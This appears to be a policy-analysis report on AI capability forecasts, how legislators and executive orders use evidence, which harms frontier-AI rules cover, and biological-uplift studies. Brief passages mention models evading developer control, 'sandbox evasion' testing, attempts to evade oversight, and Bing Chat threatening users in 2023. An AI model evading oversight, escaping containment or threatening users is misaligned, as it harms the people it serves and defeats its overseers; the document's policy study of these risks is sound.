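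The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

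Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

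The largest uncertainty is how well the results carry over to ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. When METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

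Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 implied that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The comparison is rough because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours; Naam reconstructed it from a separate index of AI ability. Still, a legislator who took METR's chart as a guide to office work would probably expect too much of current models.

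Forecasters have nonetheless underestimated how quickly the measure itself would rise. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos before the survey closed.

### From *AI 2027* to the November update

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its detail makes the events easy to picture, but can also make the scenario seem more likely than it is, even though every added event is another thing that has to happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the story's measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure they later revised to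 about 75%.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI capable enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

The group's model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much computing power an automated coder would need. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would be long enough for an AI to replace the engineers. The three came to prefer estimates of how much AI already speeds up engineers' work.

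The sharpest change came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that happening by then below 4%.

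Everyone in the group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group's simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors. It also favours pausing or slowing frontier AI development.

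Outsiders cannot fully check the most important input. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecast, METR's assessment and Anthropic's own statements therefore all depend heavily on one company's internal data.

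### Why the answers differ

| Source | Who made the estimate | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Panel experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
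| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The report's authors | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The report's authors | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The 2027 and 2050 dates could both be right, because an AI company could automate its own research long before a commercial system outperformed good lawyers, accountants and managers at an affordable price. The panel would then need time to notice and agree that this had happened.

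But the different milestones explain only part of the gap. The last estimate in the table is for an ability at least as broad as the panel's definition of AGI, and the AI Futures forecast gives it up to a 65% chance before 2028. The median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. The main disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. The AI Futures forecast predicts that automated researchers will greatly speed up further progress. Someone who expects experiments, computing power or tasks that need judgement to hold them back can accept the first milestone in 2027 and still expect the second much later.

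The panel answered six months before METR assessed Anthropic, and some members might give earlier dates now. The AI Futures forecasters are a small group who chose to work on this question, in most cases because they thought powerful AI might come soon. A broad panel avoids this selection bias but includes people who follow the latest models less closely.

### Which officials cited them?

The extinction statement received the most prominent official attention. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, as did Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in a speech the following month before the Bletchley Park summit. Both used it to show that experts took an extreme risk seriously, but it gave no indication of how soon to act.

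None of the legal texts compared earlier cites an expert survey, a forecast or a METR measurement. Bommasani and colleagues told California's governor that experts disagree about how to define AGI, whether anyone can build it, and when. This was accurate, and it let them recommend transparency without committing to a date for AGI.

The California Assembly committee's 2025 hearing paper cited the *AI 2027* scenario, so legislators had access to it, but nothing in SB 53 depends on the scenario's dates.

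Vice President JD Vance is the most senior American official known to have read *AI 2027*. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he said he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests. He did not give the title, but the guest was Kokotajlo and the paper was *AI 2027*. Vance said he worried about such risks. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

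He had read the forecast but had not adopted its authors' remedy, and the administration opposed state AI laws later that year. The interview is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but it does not show that the scenario influenced any decision.

Witnesses gave Congress timelines more directly. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two to three years. At the same hearing, Bengio said human-level AI might be anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades away. In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic told a House committee that he expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. He did not have to support this with a survey, and the members had no easy way to compare his expectation with other experts' views.

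In the statements Roll Call quotes, the House members behind the June 2026 draft did not give a date or mention a forecast. Jay Obernolte described the draft as a response to the rapid advance of AI, and Lori Trahan said the threats were "here and growing by the day".

### Public opinion

Polls also influence legislators by indicating what voters want or will tolerate. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

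The public was less hopeful even though it expected slower progress. Its median date for a model that could complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Public concern therefore does not seem to depend on believing that superintelligence is near. A politician can respond to it without taking a view on timelines, for instance by addressing AI's effects on jobs or personal relationships (66.7% of the public expected AI to make personal relationships worse).

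The California record includes polling. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. They use it to show that opinion was divided, and it did not clearly support either strict or light rules.

### The timelines inside the rules

A rule's deadlines can imply a speed of progress even if the rule doesn't state one, because they determine how much AI may change before anyone has to act. METR's doubling times give a rough sense of how large that change could be. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. The table applies this formula to the main deadlines, using both the original doubling time and the one reported in November 2026.

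| Rule | Period | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident reports in California and Illinois | 15 days | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| Government access under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Government access in the leaked May draft | Up to 90 days | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| California's review of its definitions | 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
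| Preemption in the House draft | 3 years | 35 times | About 1,000 times |

These are extrapolations of one measure, and the three-year figures are especially doubtful. A thousandfold increase from a working week would be about 20 years of work, far beyond anything METR has tested. A longer horizon also does not make a model more dangerous by the same factor.

The 30-day access period works at either speed if its purpose is to test one finished model. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a month allows for a basic evaluation but leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result. The period is short compared with the gap between releases, which was two and a half months for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, according to Cotra. A 90-day review would have lasted longer than that gap.

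The review has a different weakness if AI Futures is right. AI Futures is most concerned about what happens when a company uses AI to build better AI, which can begin long before the company plans to release anything. Executive Order 14409 ties government access to a coming release, so it might miss that period. The House draft would cover it better because it would require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model's attempts to evade oversight.

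California's yearly review suits gradual progress. If the panel's median forecast is right, California will have more than 20 chances to adjust its definitions before AGI. If the November forecast is right, AI will replace human AI researchers after the first recommendation, due by 1 January 2027, but before the second.

The deadlines for reporting incidents depend less on long-term timelines than on how quickly a single incident can spread. A 15-day deadline is reasonable for a problem that people need time to understand, but slow for an attack by AI agents, which can take thousands of actions before anyone notices. The 24-hour deadline helps only when a company recognises an imminent threat to life, and the breach of Hugging Face might not have met that test.

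The three-year preemption period fits slow or moderate progress best. If Congress had passed the draft at the start of 2027, states would have regained the power to regulate AI development in 2030, about two decades before the panel's median date for AGI. On the AI Futures timeline, states could not have passed such laws during the years that mattered most. That would be less of a problem if the federal rules were strong and Congress could update them quickly.

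Political opposition can explain the choice of three years without any forecast. Trahan had already faced strong opposition to preemption, according to Roll Call, and a time limit is a common way to make a disputed measure easier to accept. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 also followed lobbying, with no published estimate of how long testing would take.

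## Does the choice of evidence favour some threats over others?

Legislators cannot determine which harms to prepare for from a forecast of when AI will become powerful. The main texts on frontier models concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, and seldom mention discrimination, job loss or concentration of power. The evidence that reaches officials may have led them to focus on certain threats. They may also have judged, reasonably, that those threats should come first.

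### Which harms the texts name

The table shows which of seven harms appear in six texts. For the two state laws, it covers the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what large developers have to assess. For the institutes, it uses their 2025 mandates. The coding is the author's own, and another reader might code the borderline cases differently.

| Harm | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI | UK institute |
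|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | In its 2023 remit |
| Discrimination | Yes | No | No | No | No | Expressly left out |
| Job loss | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harm to children | Sexual abuse images | No | No | No | No | Sexual abuse |
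| Concentration of power | Market power only | No | No | No | No | No |

Only Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covered the whole list of harms, and it treated them very differently. Until the government issued guidance on testing, developers of the largest models had to report any tests of whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. This requirement did not cover discrimination, which the order addressed mainly by coordinating the enforcement of existing civil rights law. For job loss, the order commissioned two reports and a set of best practices for employers. On market power, it told agencies to promote competition and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its existing powers.

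Trump's 2026 order is the narrowest of the six texts. As published in the Federal Register, it sets up a test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and doesn't mention biological weapons, which the other five all cover. CAISI's list of "demonstrable risks" is only slightly longer, and its current NIST page gives the same three examples as in 2025.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must involve a model that does at least one of the following:

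- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

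The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has the same definition. Governor Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The threshold in SB 53 came out of the legislative process. An earlier California State Assembly bill analysis gives it as more than 100 people, and the Assembly's September 2025 analysis gives it as more than 50. The bill's findings don't explain either figure.

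The words "single incident" exclude more than the numbers do. Hiring software that unfairly rejected 100,000 applicants would not meet the definition, and neither would a chatbot that contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations. The clause on cyberattacks would probably also exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal closely directed the model, because the model would not be acting without human oversight. Yet the main danger that Mythos brought to Washington's attention was people using AI to hack.

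### How selection could skew the list

A hacking test usually has a clear result, because the model either gets into the system or fails. A researcher measuring discrimination may need an employer's records and months of decisions. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that policy based only on existing evidence will neglect harms that are hard to study. For example, developers can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but subtler biases remain in the ideas it associates with that group. Many standard tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless turned out to measure its general ability.

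Policymakers can also give a threat higher priority once testers have something to measure. In October 2026, after the summer's breaches, senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the administration asking it to test models more rigorously for security threats and for "sandbox evasion", in which a model gets out of the environment meant to contain it (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

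Ease of testing does not explain the state laws, though. By 2025 researchers had measured discrimination in real systems, including a health-care algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were. They had no comparable measurements of loss of control, yet SB 53 names loss of control and leaves out discrimination.

Developers also choose which problems to show officials. Anthropic described Mythos's hacking abilities at length. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users in February 2023, but according to Casper and colleagues, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

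Companies may also have influenced SB 53's list of harms through their own safety frameworks. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks as an "industry best practice", and the law requires large developers to publish one. OpenAI's framework already rated models on weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy, categories close to the harms in the law. Legislators may have borrowed that list, or they and the companies may have taken it from the same researchers.

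Security officials also have advantages as sources of evidence. S. 5616, a Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress, includes a warning that AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill's findings, available on GovInfo, attribute this warning to the defence and state departments, the intelligence community, a national security commission, and senior officials from energy, cybersecurity and counterterrorism agencies. These are good sources on weapons, but none specialises in employment or civil rights. Some also have classified evidence, which outsiders can hardly dispute.

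But the choice of agencies may follow from the choice of threat. Biden's order gave work to the Labor Department and the Justice Department's civil rights division because it covered jobs and discrimination. Trump's order gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency because it was about hacking. Showing that security agencies caused the narrower focus would require evidence that they were involved before the White House settled on it.

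Dramatic harms are also easier to remember. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed far more. A released pathogen is easier to picture than thousands of unfair loan refusals. But everyday harms can be vivid too. After widely reported suicides of teenagers who had confided in AI, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53.

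### Biological weapons as a test case

Officials acted early on biological risk, and researchers later ran controlled studies, so it is possible to check the warnings against the results.

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told senators that Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks with biosecurity experts. He said that AI tools could already fill in some of the hard-to-learn steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that the tools would fill in all of those steps within two to three years. Anthropic did not publish the details, so senators could not check the study. The other prominent evidence was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group.

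The order Biden signed that October imposed reporting duties, set a lower compute threshold for biological models, and commissioned studies of how much AI increased the risk. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate the potential for misuse and the Defense Department 120 days to arrange a study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

Policy therefore moved before the evidence. But the duties were fairly light, mainly reporting by developers and screening of synthetic gene orders.

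The first controlled studies came out three months later and found little effect:

- At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 small teams plan an attack on paper for *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a chatbot. Expert judges' scores showed no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.
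- OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students for *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024). It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Accuracy on written tasks was 0.88 points out of 10 higher for biologists with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

With only 12 teams, RAND could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its result is still more credible than OpenAI's because RAND had helped with the order and had no obvious reason to play down the risk. OpenAI had a commercial reason to do so, although it reported that GPT-4 might help slightly.

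Later models did much better on written tests. In April 2025 Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. The next month Anthropic reported a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%. Each figure had a margin of about 13 percentage points, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic gave the model stricter safeguards partly because of the trial.

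*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, which is harder than writing a plan. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

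Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together, the two studies suggest that 2025 models helped novices much more with knowledge than with practical skill.

Amodei described the models of 2023 accurately. His forecast came partly true within the period he gave. Models became very good at the written steps, but the laboratory trial did not show that they could fill in all the missing steps. That trial used models from mid-2025, and those available in December 2026 are much stronger, so its result offers little reassurance about them. None of these studies measured how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

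Comparisons with the internet also matter for SB 53's exclusion of publicly accessible information, and governments are still working out how to make these comparisons. In late 2026 the former CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives a user. NIST says the comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

The California record shows some selection of evidence. The Assembly committee's hearing paper of May 2025 relied on the MIT exercise for evidence on biological weapons, although the RAND and OpenAI studies had been public for 16 months. Staff may have remembered the MIT exercise because it was more striking. But the paper also omitted the virology test, published the month before, which would have strengthened the case for concern. A fuller account would have left members less certain, though not necessarily less worried.

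### Other explanations for the focus on security

One rival explanation is that these harms are the most severe. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected toll is 10,000. A legislator who finds the higher figure plausible has good reason to put biological weapons ahead of most other harms, but that ranking depends on a probability nobody has measured.

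Some experts outside the AI industry favour a narrow focus for similar reasons. In its comment on Trump's AI Action Plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advised against "excessive regulations that attempt to eliminate all potential risks". It wanted the government to concentrate on stopping adversaries and other malicious actors from using AI to create weapons that could cause mass harm. The center specialises in biosecurity, so its advice reflects both its expertise and its choice of subject.

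Federal power is clearest in national security. Biden could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on dangerous models, and Trump could direct the NSA to test them. Neither president could create a new right to sue over a biased hiring decision without Congress. This helps explain the focus of the two executive orders, but not that of the state laws, since states have broad power over employment, insurance and consumer protection.

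A better explanation for the state laws is that they deal with the most capable models, and some harms don't depend on capability. A simple scoring program can discriminate against job applicants. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss it, so a legislator who cared about discrimination would have good reason to write a different law.

Most AI bills are not about frontier models. Colorado's 2024 AI act, for example, covers systems that help make important decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance and similar matters. Most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the RAISE Act as an exception.

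The answer therefore depends on which laws are counted. Catastrophic risks dominate the frontier laws, everyday harms dominate state AI legislation as a whole, and military uses dominate the AI provisions that Congress has enacted. A critic could conclude that lawmakers ignore discrimination by looking only at frontier laws, or that they ignore catastrophe by looking at all state bills.

However, the number of bills doesn't show which harms people are protected from. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Colorado's bill, and legislators later postponed the start of the law from February to June 2026. Newsom vetoed a bill on automated workplace decisions in the same month that he signed the chatbot law. In his December 2025 order, Trump criticised Colorado's act by name, arguing that it might force models to "produce false results". His criticism of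 a state law that addresses everyday harms suggests that the administration isn't simply leaving those harms to the states. The order did make an exception for children, as it directed officials not to propose overriding state child safety laws.

### Critics on both sides

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use protective technology to avoid or reshape regulation. They argue that some privacy tools help companies place their data handling outside existing rules. Safety evaluations and alignment techniques, which aim to make a model behave as intended, can direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A safety measure might have this effect even if it works as advertised. Their argument goes further than the complaints about industry influence from Leach and from Birhane and colleagues, because it applies to the safety work itself.

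Executive Order 14409 fits this account well because it relies on voluntary tests to deal with a danger that a developer demonstrated. Other critics saw a similar pattern a year earlier. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, published in Tech Policy Press, called the American institute's new mission "unsurprising" at a time when technology companies were doing well in Washington.

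SB 1047 is the main difficulty for this argument. The bill addressed catastrophic risk, and most large AI companies opposed it or had serious doubts about it. If concern about catastrophe mainly served to keep regulation away, they should have been more receptive to the bill. The companies seem to have objected to binding duties whatever harm those duties addressed. Yew and Judge's argument is therefore more convincing about how governments regulate than about which threats they choose.

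The opposite complaint is that lawmakers neglect catastrophic risks because nobody can yet point to a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues compare this to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those missions were real evidence, but they made engineers too confident.

Opponents of regulation have cited a lack of evidence to oppose rules on both catastrophic harm and discrimination, although people worried about one of these threats often see those worried about the other as rivals for attention. Casper and colleagues quote a letter to Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre, who said there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of AI discrimination.

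### What would show that the evidence was skewed

A panel with no ties to developers could test for skew by estimating the likelihood and size of each harm in the table. Finding that the strictest duties applied to the harms with the highest estimates would suggest sound priorities. It would be good evidence of skew if two harms had similar estimates but the texts imposed duties only for the one with a convenient test or a recent demonstration. None of the six texts gives a probability for any harm or explains how the harms were ranked.

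Officials' reactions to new results would also help show whether they favour some threats over others. An official who sets priorities by risk should pay less attention to a threat after a large, well-run study finds little danger, and more attention to an everyday harm after a study finds it serious. An official who responds only to alarming results about security is not weighing the evidence evenly.

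On these criteria, Executive Order 14409 is the most likely to reflect a skewed choice of evidence. It covers only hacking, the threat that Anthropic had just demonstrated, even though no published study in early 2026 had shown that biological weapons no longer mattered. The administration might reply that it was dealing with biological risk elsewhere, since its AI Action Plan called for screening orders of synthetic genes and CAISI's mandate still included biosecurity. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know whether officials in May 2026 decided to leave biological risk to other programmes or never discussed it.

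## How much evidence should lawmakers require before they act?

Nobody knows reliably how likely most of the potential harms from frontier AI are, so lawmakers must decide how much uncertainty to accept before they act. In 2025, two groups of researchers gave answers that sound opposed, although both groups want many of the same laws.

### The case for evidence-based policy

In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science*. The group included the California Report's three leaders and its two lead writers, and the article takes a similarly broad view of evidence. It points out that economic officials accept theory and forecasts as well as data. Health policy has a formal system, called GRADE, for rating how far to trust a body of studies, but AI policy has no equivalent.

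The group wants evidence to be actionable as well as credible, so it stresses marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to an existing danger. Someone who designs a pathogen with a chatbot's help still has to buy biological materials, so screening by sellers would stop some attackers whether or not they had used AI. Assessing marginal risk helps officials see which part of the problem is new and where a rule would do the most good.

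Much of the article is about producing evidence that does not exist yet. It recommends that policymakers:

- encourage developers to test models before release with outside evaluators, who would disclose whether the developer paid them and how much time and access they had;
- require major companies to tell the public, and not only governments, about their safety practices;
- monitor harms after release, including through incident reports;
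- protect researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, since companies can now ban or sue them for it;
- strengthen defences that already have good evidence behind them, such as basic software security;
- help scientists work out what they agree on.

It also suggests "if-then" protocols, in which officials decide in advance what they will do if a certain result appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on how to respond to it.

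### The case against a high bar

A 2024 web version of the *Science* article, by 17 of the same researchers, held that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The best-known reply came from Casper and colleagues, five months before the *Science* article was published. They objected that such a standard favours delay, and that the web version's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them.

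They also complained that five of the 17, including a Meta vice president, had not disclosed ties to companies. The *Science* article lists its authors' company ties, replaces the milestones with more specific measures and leaves out the sentence about a high standard. It also warns, citing Casper and colleagues, that people have misused calls for evidence. The criticism may well have prompted some of these changes.

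Casper and colleagues mainly argue that waiting may not produce the evidence lawmakers lack. Companies hold much of the data and do much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Companies also have a reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a design flaw, an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury. A company that follows this advice will have less evidence to disclose, no matter how long lawmakers wait.

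They therefore separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of these in full and five in part. The United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

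The two papers largely agree on testing, disclosure, monitoring and incident reports. They differ more on what should be mandatory. The *Science* article would "incentivize" testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would require it.

A badly designed reporting rule can reduce the supply of evidence. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments, it has a reason to do fewer of them. Casper and colleagues are therefore too quick to call the downside of process rules negligible, though they are right that the largest developers had already promised to do much of the work these rules require.

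### Does the comparison with tobacco hold?

Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the source of three quotations that call for more evidence. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

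The quotations do sound alike, but an honest request for evidence about a risk that turned out to be small would sound the same. The tobacco industry's doubt was dishonest because experts already knew that smoking causes lung cancer, as the US surgeon general had reported in 1964. Experts have reached no such conclusion about AI-enabled pandemics or loss of control. AI companies have also publicised some of the dangers themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos, whereas cigarette makers did not advertise the risk of cancer.

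The comparison is stronger on who controls the data. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach, the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Outsiders therefore learned a lot about the models' behavior but much less about the company's mistakes.

The concept of marginal risk can also be used to argue for delay. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that funds campaigns against strict AI rules. In 2024 he wrote that governments should depart from the existing regulatory regime only "once we understand the marginal risks". The *Science* article applies the same concept to choosing what to study and where to intervene, but does not make it a condition for every new rule.

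The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Each release looks like a small change, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). Comparing each model with the tools people had before the first release would reveal the increase.

### The evidence dilemma in numbers

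Lawmakers face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose a useless or harmful rule, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Consider an invented rule that costs $50 million a year and would avert a fifth of a $10 billion loss, or $2 billion. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of the loss, p, satisfies:

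p × $2 billion > $50 million, so p > 2.5%

The rule's effectiveness matters as much as the danger. If it averted only a twentieth of the loss, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 10% to justify the rule. People who argue about whether a catastrophe is likely often overlook whether the proposed rule would do much about it.

Now suppose legislators think the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The rule loses $30 million a year at 1% and gains $50 million at 5%, for an average gain of $10 million, so it is worth adopting. But if a year of research would reveal the true figure, legislators could then keep the rule only if the chance is 5%, which would raise the average gain to $25 million in each later year (half of $50 million).

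| Choice | First year | Each later year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule and never review it | $10 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | $25 million | $225 million |
| Adopt now, then keep or repeal it after a year | $10 million | $25 million | $235 million |

The case for waiting depends on how hard a rule would be to undo. The best argument for waiting is that it works much better than a permanent rule, but a rule that legislators can repeal works slightly better than waiting. An expiry date or a compulsory review can weaken the case for waiting, though companies won't get back what they have already spent on compliance.

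The figures also assume that the research happens. If developers hold the data and share none of it, legislators will know no more after a year of waiting and will have lost a year of the rule's benefits. In this example, a disclosure requirement that revealed the true chance would be worth up to $135 million, the difference between the last total and the first. Real disclosures would never reveal the chance exactly, but even partial information could be worth far more than the paperwork costs.

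Irreversible harm changes the result more sharply. Suppose the loss cannot be repaired and costs $10 billion a year for 30 years, or $300 billion in total without discounting. The rule would then avert $60 billion, and the break-even chance would fall to about 0.08%. Both legislators' estimates are far above that, so further research could not change their decision. At their average estimate of 3%, delaying the rule by a year would have an expected cost of about $1.75 billion.

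This reasoning is easy to abuse because anyone can justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough loss. It is most useful when the rule would impose little burden, there is good reason to think it would work, and the harm would be permanent. A burdensome ban with doubtful effects needs better evidence, even if the feared harm is enormous.

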